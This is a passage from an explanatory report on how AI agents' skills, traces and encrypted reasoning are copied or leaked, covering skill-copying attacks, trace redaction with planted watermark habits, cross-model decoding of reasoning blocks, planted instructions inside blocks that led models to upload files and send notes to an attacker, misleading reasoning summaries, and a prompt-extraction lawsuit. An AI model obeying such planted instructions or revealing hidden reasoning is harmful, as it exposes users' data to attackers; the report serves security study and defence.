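| Weaker agent, no skills | 7.01% |
| Helper model, no skills | 28.29% |
| Weaker agent, skills rewritten from its own failures | 43.28% |
| Weaker agent, skills rewritten from its failures and the victim's success | 71.27% |

Seeing the victim agent succeed added 28 points. The other 36 points of improvement came without it, so a competitor with a good helper model could have achieved more than half of the gain by studying its own agent's mistakes. Two other helper models gave similar final results, 70.45% and 73.52%, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-5.6-Sol.

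### Copying without the trace

The attribution test doesn't show how much would leak if the victim returned only its finished work, because the record of a successful run also contains the steps. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried to rebuild skills from final answers and returned files alone. Its method sends ordinary tasks, chosen so that different possible rules would produce different results, and uses the answers to rule out guesses without ever asking about the skill. The attack needed about 32 tasks per skill with an input detector, an output filter and SkillGuard-5 all running.

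The rebuilt skills shared little text with the originals, and almost none of the exact numbers matched. They still provided between 35.8% and 86.8% of the real skills' benefit, depending on which model the victim ran on. This benefit was measured by the intermediate checks an agent passed on new tasks.

Tsai and colleagues then repeated the attack on Claude Opus 5 with the same tasks, but let the attacker see the tool calls. The success rate on new tasks was 31.4% with no skills and 62.9% with the real ones. Skills rebuilt without seeing the tool calls reached 40.0%, about a quarter of the real skills' benefit, while those rebuilt with the tool calls reached 56.7%, about four-fifths of it.

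This comparison rests on only five tasks, and the attack's results are erratic. In a separate run on the same model without the trace, an agent using the skills it produced passed fewer intermediate checks than an agent with no skills (39.5% against 56.6%). Some of the 17-point gain could therefore be luck. Still, the comparison agrees with Lyu and colleagues' result, and together they suggest that hiding the trace slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

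Geng and colleagues also copied skills from traces, by comparing how an agent did harmless tasks normally and after being told not to use its skills. The copied skills raised success rates by 6.88 points on average, while the real ones raised them by about 9. Skills that a model wrote from a one-paragraph description of the task raised them by 3.25 points, so part of the copied skills' gain came from general knowledge rather than copying.

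### The trace as audit evidence

Vendors have good reasons to show traces. Users who can see what an agent is doing can interrupt or redirect it before it wastes an hour on the wrong file. Afterwards, they can use the trace to find what went wrong, such as the planted line that caused the planner's odd overnight stop. A customer in law or medicine may have to show which documents an agent relied on.

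For these purposes, a trace has to show what the agent looked up, what results it got, what it checked and how it recovered from errors. CapaTheft uses the same details. In the economics task, the agent confirms that the years match. This step would reassure an auditor, and it is also the step that the weaker agent was missing.

Lyu and colleagues tested four defences against CapaTheft on five types of task, with Codex as the victim.

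| Defence | Tasks the copier passed |
|---|---|
| None | 79.07% |
| SkillGuard-5 | 74.12% |
| Input detector | 72.35% |
| Output filter | 70.84% |
| Redacted traces | 68.21% |

SkillGuard-5, the detector and the filter protect the text of the skill, which doesn't help much because an attacker can start from a public skill and learn the rest from the trace. Redaction, which removes details from the trace, worked best, but it left the copier with about four-fifths of the victim's advantage over an agent without skills. The copier could still see the finished work and its own failures.

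### Redacting the trace

*RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) introduced the redaction method that Lyu and colleagues tested. The method is meant to let customers see what an agent did without revealing the know-how behind it.

The skill's owner runs the method before releasing a trace. A language model reads the task and the skill files and lists what needs protection, such as formulas, thresholds, checking routines and unusual tool choices. A person then removes duplicates. A second model rewrites the trace, replacing steps that reveal a listed item with more general descriptions. It keeps the final output, the evidence of tool use and the order of events. In the planner's trace, "rejected the 10:42 because its eleven-minute change is under the limit of twelve" might become "rejected a connection with too short a change".

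Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 75 long tasks with 154 skills and tried three ways of reusing traces: writing a new skill from them, refining skills over several rounds with a team of agents, and looking up similar traces during a new task. The table shows the share of steps completed correctly, averaged over six models.

| Method of reuse | Original traces | Redacted traces |
|---|---|---|
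| Skills written from traces | 73.5% | 67.5% |
| Skills refined by several agents | 73.7% | 66.3% |
| Looking up similar traces | 71.8% | 65.5% |

Agents with no skills scored 68.0%, and agents with the real skills scored 76.5%. Original traces provided a large part of the skills' benefit, but redacted traces led to slightly lower scores than having no skills.

When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite traces without giving it the list of protected items, skills written from the rewritten traces still kept about half of the real skills' benefit in tests on Claude Opus 4.6. An owner therefore has to draw up a list for each task and redo it when the skill changes. Even with the list, 29.4% of the protected items remained in the traces.

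Lyu and colleagues found redaction much less effective, probably because they tested a stronger attacker. The three reuse methods work from released traces. CapaTheft also starts with extracted skills and lets the weaker agent practise, so it can fill in some of what redaction removes.

Xu and colleagues report that redacted traces keep between 91.0% and 96.6% of final answers, tool names, required output fields and similar items. These figures measure only how much is kept, so they don't show whether an auditor could use the trace to find a mistake. For example, if the planner had applied a limit of two minutes instead of twelve, the redacted line about "too short a change" would look the same. Thresholds and formulas are the details an owner most wants to hide, and errors in them do the most damage.

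The method's second part makes this worse. To catch copiers, it inserts harmless habits into some of the traces, such as a fixed action at the start of a task. If a competitor trains a model on those traces, the model picks up the habit, and the owner can trigger it with a particular phrase. The two simplest habits showed up in at least 93.6% of test runs on models trained on such traces, with false alarms in at most 1.9%. Two subtler ones showed up in 16% to 32%. Xu and colleagues call this statistical evidence and say it doesn't prove ownership.

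But a customer who reads a marked trace sees inserted tool calls that the agent never made, with results that no tool returned. That might be acceptable in published examples, but it seems a bad idea in a record that someone may need for a billing dispute or an accident investigation.

An owner can avoid part of the problem by keeping the original traces and showing them to fewer people. Lyu and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, which they haven't tested, in which ordinary users see the agent's progress and results they can verify, while authorised auditors see the individual tool calls and intermediate files. How well it worked would depend largely on how quickly a customer with a real complaint could get an auditor to investigate, and on whether a competitor could sign up as a customer with audit rights.

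### Keeping the skill off the wire

Skill-as-API, a protocol from Zhao and colleagues, limits what a caller receives. An agent that calls a skill sees the skill's name, description, version, a hint about when to use it, its input and output formats, and the level of trust it requires. The code and the system prompt stay in a program on the owner's machine. The caller sends values for the listed fields, and the owner's program drops anything else and returns the result in the agreed format.

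Four layers control access:

- Every caller has one of four trust levels, from untrusted to privileged, and each skill sets a minimum.
- Trust runs down. A caller drops a level after three failures in a row, and also when a joint project ends, so one piece of work together doesn't lead to permanent access.
- The owner can hide a skill completely. A caller who asks for a hidden skill gets the same error message as one who asks for a skill that doesn't exist.
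- The caller's text reaches the model only as a user message and never becomes part of the system prompt.

The gain over existing protocols is smaller than the name suggests and consists mainly of hidden skills and expiring trust. MCP and A2A also keep a skill's code from callers, because they run it on the owner's server. The last layer is close to what chat platforms generally do, and researchers still extracted prompts from most of the app-store applications they attacked. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still reveal its instructions when a user asks.

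Zhao and colleagues tried the protocol on a code review involving three agents. The reviewing agent's checklist, about 1,200 characters long, didn't appear in any message that the coordinating agent received, and ten injection attempts failed to extract it. They fairly call this an illustrative spot check. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and at that rate an attacker would usually succeed within three tries. The reviewing agent also returns its findings as a list of free text, which is long enough to hold the checklist.

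Zhao and colleagues also exclude attacks that copy a skill from many of its legitimate outputs, which they consider a basic limit of any skill that others can call. Tsai and colleagues carried out this kind of attack. They expect narrow interfaces of this kind to hide file names, tables and intermediate results, but not to stop someone who can send many well-chosen tasks and get precise answers. To stop that, a vendor would also have to watch for suspicious series of requests or make its answers less precise, which would make the service worse for all paying customers.

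Skill-as-API protects the owner's methods by giving the caller no trace. If the planner offered its wheelchair skill this way, the booking site would send two stations and an arrival time and get back a route. If that route took someone to a station with a broken lift, the site couldn't tell whether the planner had read an out-of-date notice, misread a current one or never checked.

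## Reasoning that developers store but cannot read

A caller who receives only a route has no record to investigate. Developers who build directly on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do receive the model's reasoning trace, but it is encrypted, and their software has to store it and send it back.

Suppose the two-person firm moves its travel planner to its own server and calls a model through the provider's API, which makes the firm an integrating developer. A customer writes that she has just had a hip operation and can't manage stairs. The model reasons about this and asks for a timetable search. The API returns that request along with the reasoning, which is in an encrypted block. The firm's server runs the search and sends everything back, including the block, which the provider decrypts so that the model can continue. The firm's logs now probably contain reasoning about her hip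 that the firm can't read.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that in July 2026 an ordinary API customer could read most such blocks, including those from other people's conversations. The providers have since stopped that attack.

### Why the reasoning leaves the provider's servers

Providers hide reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the provider's output. A reasoning trace is better training material than an answer because it shows the intermediate steps. The trace can also contain harmful details or other material that the model leaves out of its answer.

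A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but would then have to store it for every unfinished conversation. Some customers also don't want the provider to keep their data. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning when a developer turns storage off or has a zero-data-retention arrangement. The developer then stores the encrypted reasoning, and the provider needs to keep only a key.

The provider also has to prevent developers from editing the stored reasoning. A model treats the reasoning it gets back as its own, so a developer who could change it could steer the model.

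In authenticated encryption, the provider uses a secret key to scramble the text, so nobody without the key can read it. The provider then calculates a tag, a short code that depends on the key and the scrambled text. If anyone changes a character, the tag no longer matches and the API rejects the block. The tag can also cover readable details called associated data, such as an account number.

But a copy of a genuine block still has a matching tag. To restrict a block to one account or conversation, a provider has to include that account or conversation in the associated data and check it each time.

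### Blocks that worked almost anywhere

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs rejected altered blocks of encrypted reasoning but accepted unaltered ones in other conversations and other accounts (Green 2026, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number reappeared in a new conversation on a different account. Green inferred that each provider probably used one key for all its customers.

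He couldn't reliably get the models to reveal what a block contained, because they mostly followed instructions to keep it private. When he reported the problem, OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce it, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

Panfilov and colleagues got further because a block from one model also worked with other models from the same provider. Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models had weaker safeguards. The researchers passed a strong model's block to a cheaper model, which received the decrypted text as its own earlier reasoning and could be prompted to repeat it. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the provider decrypted the block for the cheaper model.

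In July 2026 the providers differed in how far their blocks could travel:

- Any Claude model in the test could use any other's blocks, except that only Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, could use Fable 5's.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use one another's blocks and those of older models. The older models could use only their own.
- Any Gemini model in the test could use any other's.

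The Fable 5 exception shows that Anthropic could already restrict which models could use a block. For the other models, the privacy of a strong model's reasoning was limited by the weakest model that could use it.

### Checking the recovered text

Nobody outside the providers has the original traces, so the researchers checked the recovered reasoning indirectly. The APIs report how many reasoning tokens a model used, because customers pay for them. The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, recovered the reasoning, and compared its token count with the count the API reported.

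In a summary published by the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues put the median ratio of recovered to original length at 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length. A model that was inventing the reasoning would have had to match the original length by chance on one problem after another, so the recovered text is probably close to the original. Similar length doesn't prove that the wording is the same, though, and any particular word could be wrong.

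Decoding 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720 at the prices of Anthropic's cheap Haiku 4.5 model. An attacker who took the blocks from public logs would also have avoided the cost of generating them with the stronger model.

### What was in the public logs

Developers publish agent sessions so that others can reproduce or continue the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, decoded 315,320 blocks, and had a language model search them for private information. The model found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but because a session has many blocks, 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one item.

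The 367 figure overstates the harm to real people, because some sessions were benchmark runs in which the user and their passport were invented. Sessions with real users still yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 130 names and 36 postal addresses.

Decoding the blocks from the genuine sessions yielded 704 private items of all kinds. Of these, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the same log, where anyone could have found them without decoding anything. This overlap suggests that the decoding was accurate. The other 64 appeared only in the blocks. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have stayed in the blocks after the developer deleted them from the visible text. A few could be decoding errors, since there is no visible copy to check them against.

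Cleaning a log could itself create a leak. When a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a session, the model sometimes reread the history and listed them all in its hidden reasoning. The secrets were gone from the visible log, but a new block of hidden reasoning contained them. In one published session, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex listed API keys this way before the user put the project on GitHub.

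The two-person firm would have the same problem if the customer asked it to delete her medical details. It could search its logs for "hip" and delete every match, but the search wouldn't find the word inside a block, so the only safe course would be to delete the blocks too. In its developer documentation, Anthropic tells developers who remove a secret from a conversation to remove every reasoning block after the point where the secret first appeared. The model then has to continue without that reasoning.

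It may be too late to delete logs that are already public, because someone could have copied them. Developers can replace exposed API keys, but not private information such as a customer's medical history.

### Instructions inside a block

An attacker can also use a block to plant instructions. They get a model to reason about an instruction, keep the resulting block, and insert it into a session log that they share. When someone resumes the session, the model reads the instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning. This is indirect prompt injection, but neither the victim nor a filter that scans the conversation can read the planted text. The tag doesn't prevent this, because the provider did produce the block.

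In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide to a presentation. Following instructions in a block from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the file to an outside server. In another test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 resumed a long research task and sent its working notes to the attacker after every update.

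These demonstrations don't show how often such an attack would succeed. A careful user could have noticed the upload command in the script, but it would be easier to miss in a long task with hundreds of tool calls. For now, anyone who resumes a stranger's session has to trust text that nobody outside the provider can check.

### What each fix would break

The researchers propose several fixes, most of which restrict where a block will work. Developers had legitimate uses for much of that freedom.

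| Fix | What it would prevent | What it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each block to an account | Strangers reading blocks from a shared log | Moving a conversation to another account, or continuing someone else's published run |
| Tie each block to its conversation | Reuse of a single block elsewhere | Summarising or editing old messages, and branching a conversation, unless the provider supports these separately |
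| Tie each block to a model | A weaker model revealing a stronger one's reasoning | Switching to a cheaper model partway through |
| Keep reasoning on the provider's servers | Copying of blocks altogether | Simple, storage-free APIs, and probably some zero-retention arrangements |
| Retire the old keys | Decoding of blocks that are already public | Paused sessions that customers still want to resume |

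Tying a block to its entire history would be too strict, because a developer who shortened an old message would invalidate everything after it. The researchers instead propose a chain in which the associated data of each new block includes a fingerprint:

fingerprint for block n + 1 = H(user, session, H(reasoning in block n, salt₂), salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. The salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. If an attacker moves a single block to a new session, its session and preceding block no longer match, so the provider rejects the block.

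The researchers acknowledge that the chain alone wouldn't stop someone from replaying a whole conversation in order. They also suggest that providers never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this rule would also stop ordinary conversations, because a developer's software resends the earlier blocks with each request.

Two incidents in early 2026 show what such checks can break. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that in January, reasoning blocks from one cloud platform failed on another for several hours, and that the company advised customers not to mix platforms. In February, *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) described a similar failure at LiteLLM, whose software can spread requests over several accounts. OpenAI's API rejected blocks that came from a different organisation. So OpenAI had some check on organisations before Green's tests, but it evidently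 didn't cover every case, because he moved blocks between accounts in May.

### What the providers have changed

All three providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published detailed rules.

| Restriction | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Blocks from newer, stronger models generally don't work in weaker ones | API drops reasoning after a change of model family or a move to a weaker model |
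| Account | Blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the original account or a linked one | API drops reasoning after a change of organisation and, from GPT-6.2, after a change in the end user's identifier |
| Conversation | On newer models, an edit before a block causes an error, unless the developer chooses to drop the block | From GPT-6.2, API drops reasoning if someone edits or inserts earlier content |

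Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, gives distillation as the main reason for the conversation check. It confirms that users could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. The check first applied to accounts created from 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among them. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it now applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

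The check broke some integrations. Many agents shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change their tools partway through a task, and any of these can now cause errors. Anthropic has added its own ways to summarise a conversation and change tools without editing earlier turns. On 2 November it also began testing a service that keeps a conversation on its servers for a short time. Anthropic offers the service as a way to speed up requests, but it is also a step towards the server-side storage the researchers proposed.

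OpenAI's approach causes fewer outright failures, but a developer may not notice that the model has lost its earlier reasoning. The API lists what it dropped and why, so a developer who sees an agent repeating work can check that list first.

Older Claude models can still use one another's blocks, and the account rule doesn't cover blocks from models before Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic may use other means to stop people from reading these blocks. But a developer who published logs from those models should treat any secrets in the logs as exposed, especially because someone may have decoded the blocks before the fix.

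Google's changes are less clear. Google's *Thought signatures*, as it stood in August 2026, tells developers to return its encrypted blocks unchanged. It doesn't describe any rule that ties a block to an account or session.

### What better encryption can't fix

A model has to read the decrypted reasoning to continue from it. Anyone who can get the model to repeat that reasoning can read it without breaking the encryption, so Panfilov and colleagues call it "semi-hidden".

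The length of a block can also reveal information. Green gave a model a secret, then asked it to do a long calculation if one bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the block was longer and the response slower when the bit was 1. An outsider with only a chat window could measure the delay. Application developers can avoid the risk by keeping secrets out of the model's input, as OWASP recommends for system prompts.

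Developers who want to know a model's reasoning have to rely on the provider's summary, which isn't always accurate. On one mathematics competition problem, the decoded reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 began with the correct answer, apparently from memory, followed by an attempt to derive it, but the summary described an orderly solution. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of misleading summaries, though they don't give a rate.

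### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

A competitor may not need the real reasoning. In March 2026, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* introduced Trace Inversion, which generates a plausible substitute from a model's answers and, where available, its summaries. Like copying skills from visible tool calls, this method uses material that the customer normally receives.

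The method has three stages:

1. The attacker collects questions, reasoning and answers from an open model that shows its reasoning, and has another model summarise the reasoning in the style of a commercial provider. A third model, the inverter, learns to write out the full reasoning from the question, the summary and the answer. Its training minimises −log p(t | x, b, y), where x is the question, b the summary, y the answer and t the real reasoning. The value falls as the inverter assigns the real reasoning a higher probability.
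2. The attacker sends new questions to the commercial model and gives its answers and summaries to the inverter, which writes reasoning to fit them.
3. The attacker trains a smaller student model on the questions, the invented reasoning and the commercial model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with 10,000 questions, which cost $173. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They trained one inverter on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model, and another on reasoning from a much weaker version of R1.

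| What the student learned from | MATH500 (mathematics) | JEEBench (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers only | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Weak R1's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Trace Inversion, weak R1 | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Trace Inversion, R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
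| Trace Inversion, R1, without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% |

The best result, 76.0% on MATH500, is 4.8 points above the untrained student and 7.6 points above the student trained on answers alone, which did worse than the untrained one. On JEEBench, the best inverted traces did no better than R1's own reasoning, which is free to collect. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so there was little to gain from stealing GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning.

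Training the inverter on the weaker R1 is a fairer test, because a competitor would normally want to copy a model stronger than any it can already learn from. Inversion raised the student's JEEBench score 11.9 points above what it reached by training on the weak model's own reasoning, but only 3.3 points above its score with no extra training. It didn't improve the student's performance on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. More questions helped in mathematics, and with 15,000 the student reached 80.8% on MATH500.

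Trace Inversion transfers some ability, but there is limited evidence that it can transfer a lot from a much stronger model. A competitor would probably still gain more from access to the real reasoning. When R1 was the target and the weak R1 was used to train the inverter, the student scored 36.3% on JEEBench, compared with 43.7% with R1's real traces.

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) later used worked examples to get open-weight models to write useful reasoning in their visible answers. Student models trained on this reasoning scored on average 1.23 times as high as those trained with Trace Inversion, and 96.7% as high as those trained on real traces. The paper didn't test the method on commercial models, which may resist it better.

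Account checks and stronger encryption don't affect Trace Inversion, because it doesn't use the blocks. Withholding summaries might help. A student trained without them did slightly worse on both tests than one trained on R1's own reasoning, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone seem to have added little. But paying developers would lose the only account of the model's reasoning they can read, flawed as it is.

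## Trade secret law and the OpenEvidence lawsuit

A developer whose configuration leaks despite these defences can still sue the person who extracted it. In the United States, the most natural claim is trade secret misappropriation. That claim is an awkward fit for a hosted agent, because the application may have disclosed the secret by answering a question typed into a chat window.

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company that runs a chatbot for doctors, brought a claim of this kind in February 2025 against Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal. The case ended before a court ruled on the merits, so it is still unclear whether US law protects a configuration that outsiders can extract this way. Both sides' filings set out many of the arguments a future court would have to consider.

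### The allegations

OpenEvidence's chatbot uses recent medical research to answer clinical questions. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), members of the public could ask it two questions a week. Healthcare providers got unlimited questions and a more powerful model if they registered with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number issued by a US government agency.

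OpenEvidence alleged that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 with the NPI of a medical professional in Florida. On 9 November he allegedly sent the chatbot dozens of messages designed to obtain its system prompt, some of them disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter in December and alleges that Pathway tried to get into the platform again after that.

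OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained the prompt. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but can't yet show. The complaint quotes several of Mullie's messages but none of the chatbot's replies, even though a company that runs its own platform can normally see both sides of a conversation. OpenEvidence's explanation was that Pathway might have used other accounts, under false names, that OpenEvidence hadn't found.

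### Pathway's reply

In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. A motion to dismiss argues that the complaint would fail even if its factual allegations were true, so the court doesn't weigh evidence at that stage. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) still gives the company's account of the facts. It describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot answered each disputed message by saying, in some form, that the question was outside its scope.

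Pathway didn't deny that Mullie had asked for the prompt. It said he had no NPI because he was a doctor licensed in Canada, and that he had otherwise registered under his own name and email address. It also said OpenEvidence's staff had used invalid NPIs to try out Pathway's product.

OpenEvidence made five claims. One, for unfair competition under Massachusetts law, rested on the same conduct as the others.

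| Claim | OpenEvidence's allegation | Pathway's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway tried to take the system prompt and probably succeeded | OpenEvidence never identified the secret and described only attempts |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law) | Pathway got in with someone else's credentials, and OpenEvidence spent over $5,000 responding | The site was open to the public, and Pathway obtained nothing and damaged nothing |
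| Breach of contract | Mullie gave false details and tried to get round protective measures | Users never had to accept the terms, and OpenEvidence suffered no harm |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted work) | Pathway bypassed the NPI check and the chatbot's safeguards | Neither logging in normally nor typing a prompt breaks a lock |

For the last objection, Pathway relied partly on a 2024 report from the US Copyright Office. The Office found that the ban on breaking digital locks doesn't prevent researchers from using adversarial prompts to get round a model's safeguards. Pathway read this to mean that such prompts are technically no different from ordinary ones. The finding concerned research and copyright, so it wouldn't help a court decide whether a competitor had acquired a trade secret improperly.

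### How the lawsuits ended

OpenEvidence filed similar suits in June 2025 against Doximity, which runs an online platform for doctors, and Veracity Health. Doximity then bought Pathway for about $36 million. In October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) explains that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, and the company amended that complaint six days later.

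Doximity had already filed counterclaims for false advertising and defamation, according to its quarterly filing (Doximity, 2026). The suit accusing Veracity of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service ended in a settlement, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports. A year later, OpenEvidence and Doximity also settled, according to *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026). None of the three suits is known to have produced a ruling on the merits.

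### The test for a trade secret

The trade secret claim stood out to the lawyers and law professors quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). It is also the claim that matters most to other developers, because it can lead to an injunction and large damages, and it doesn't depend on the defendant having signed anything. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law OpenEvidence used, a court would work through these steps:

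1. The information must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The defendant must have acquired it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came by improper means. Disclosing or using a secret obtained improperly also counts.

A prompt that tells a model to be polite is useful, but it would fail the first step because competitors have prompts like it. Pathway Medical pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and argued that OpenEvidence had never explained what set its own prompt apart. OpenEvidence had called the prompt a blueprint, a "brain" and a crown jewel without describing any particular instruction in it. A plaintiff can ask to file the text under seal to avoid publishing the secret it is suing over, and Pathway noted that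 OpenEvidence hadn't done so.

The travel planner's configuration would only partly qualify as a trade secret. The walking times have a stronger claim than the preference for trains on short journeys, because they took a winter to collect and a competitor can't look them up, while anyone could think of preferring trains.

OpenEvidence had more support for the second step, showing that it took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret. It said that only a handful of employees could see the prompt, that all staff signed confidentiality agreements, and that it had trained the model to resist prompt injection. The law requires only reasonable measures, so one leak wouldn't necessarily end the protection. But a defendant could point to how often hosted applications leak their prompts, and to OWASP's advice that developers shouldn't treat a system prompt as a secret. A developer who ignored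 that advice might struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable.

The third step was the weakest part of the case, because Pathway argued that the law doesn't cover a failed attempt. The act does allow an injunction against threatened misappropriation, and OpenEvidence had alleged "actual or threatened" misappropriation throughout. Damages for a prompt that never left the system would have been much harder to justify.

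Evidence that helped OpenEvidence prove one part of its claim could hurt it on another. Showing that the chatbot refused every request would help show that OpenEvidence protected its prompt, but it would also mean that Pathway acquired nothing. If the chatbot revealed the prompt, then Pathway did acquire it, but could argue that anyone might readily have found it out by asking.

### Is questioning a chatbot reverse engineering?

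That last defence works only if asking is a proper means. The act's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a finished product was made. Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret never has to publish it, and the secret can last for ever. In return, the owner has no protection against a competitor who buys the product and figures out the secret.

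Questioning a chatbot arguably counts as reverse engineering because a chatbot is built to take questions in ordinary language, so someone who asks about its instructions is using the product through the interface its owner provides. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, see a problem for existing law if users can get proprietary information "just by asking for it", because it is then unclear what information would not be readily ascertainable. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, raises the same doubt about details that a model "freely provides".

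OpenEvidence answered that testing a competitor's chatbot on ordinary questions is like buying a soft drink and tasting it, while prompt injection is like sneaking onto the premises, or posing as a trusted colleague, to get the recipe. The comparison has some force, because Mullie's messages sought the hidden text given to the model rather than its normal answers. But the company invites people to type in the chat window, and a user who asks there for the hidden text, and gets it, hasn't sneaked in anywhere. It would be different if the user claimed to work for the company.

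Gershenson and Pope also note that early litigants have drawn a parallel with conventional software. A company can sell a program and still keep its source code as a trade secret, because customers receive only a compiled version, which is very hard for people to read. The parallel supports a developer whose users see only the application's answers. It helps less if the application outputs its prompt on request, because users can't get a compiled program's source code just by asking for it.

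A judge could probably have decided the Pathway case without settling the general question. If Mullie registered with someone else's NPI, that looks like misrepresentation regardless of what he typed afterwards. Pathway Medical replied that he could have entered the same messages on the public version without an account. But according to OpenEvidence, the public version allowed two questions a week, so even 24 messages would have taken about three months.

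It is less clear whether a person can misrepresent anything to a language model. A request disguised as a medical question deceives no person, although it may bypass a deliberately built-in refusal. An undisguised request is easier to defend. Asking only ordinary questions and inferring the rules from the answers is the easiest conduct for a competitor to defend, because it is reverse engineering in the usual sense.

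### What terms of use can add

Terms of use give the owner a contract claim, and can support a trade secret claim by showing that the owner tried to protect the prompt and that the user had notice. They work best if the user clearly agreed to them. Pathway called OpenEvidence's terms a "browsewrap", meaning terms meant to bind everyone who uses a site, even though users are never asked to accept them, and argued that such terms are unenforceable under Massachusetts law. This argument is stronger for unregistered visitors than for Mullie, who had an account. OpenEvidence said that he accepted the terms by signing up, but its complaint doesn't describe a box he had to tick.

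The wording of the terms also matters. OpenEvidence said its terms prohibited prompt injection, but the clauses it quoted don't mention prompts. They forbid impersonation, attempts to circumvent "any protective technological measure", and access through software tools other than ordinary browser software. The last restriction is a poor fit for messages that a person could type into the chat window. A sentence forbidding users to extract the system prompt would have been clearer and easy to add.

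A federal appeals decision that Pathway cited held that breaking a website's terms isn't by itself hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is less certain whether breaking the terms turns reverse engineering into improper means under trade secret law. The definition of improper means mentions a duty to maintain secrecy, which isn't quite the same as a promise not to extract a prompt. The preamble to the European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive is more explicit, treating reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful unless a contract forbids it, though the law may limit such contracts. A European court would still have to decide whether someone who chats with a hosted agent has acquired a product.

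An app store's terms are normally an agreement between the user and the store. If someone extracted the planner's prompt through a store, the two-person firm might have no contract with that person and would depend on the store to enforce its rules. OpenEvidence didn't face this problem because it ran its own platform.

### Three versions of the travel planner

If the planner's prompt has no protection and a competitor gets it by asking, the firm would probably lose a trade secret case, because it took no measures of its own to keep the prompt secret and the competitor did nothing underhand. The firm could argue that, like many app developers, it expected the platform to keep prompts private, but this argument would be weaker if the platform had warned developers about leaks.

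In the second version, the prompt includes an instruction not to reveal it, and the platform's terms forbid extraction. The firm has now taken some measures to keep the prompt secret, and a competitor who works around the instruction would struggle to claim ignorance of the firm's objection. The firm's claim is plausible but could fail. It would be stronger if the competitor had lied to get an account or clicked to accept the terms, and weaker if asking once had been enough to obtain the prompt.

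In the third, the wheelchair skill runs as ordinary software on the firm's own server, as Skill-as-API would allow, and returns only routes to callers. The firm has kept the skill about as secret as a working product permits, and someone who broke into the server to copy it would have little defence. But a competitor could request hundreds of routes and work out the skill's rules from them. Such copying might be lawful even though the skill might well be a valid trade secret.

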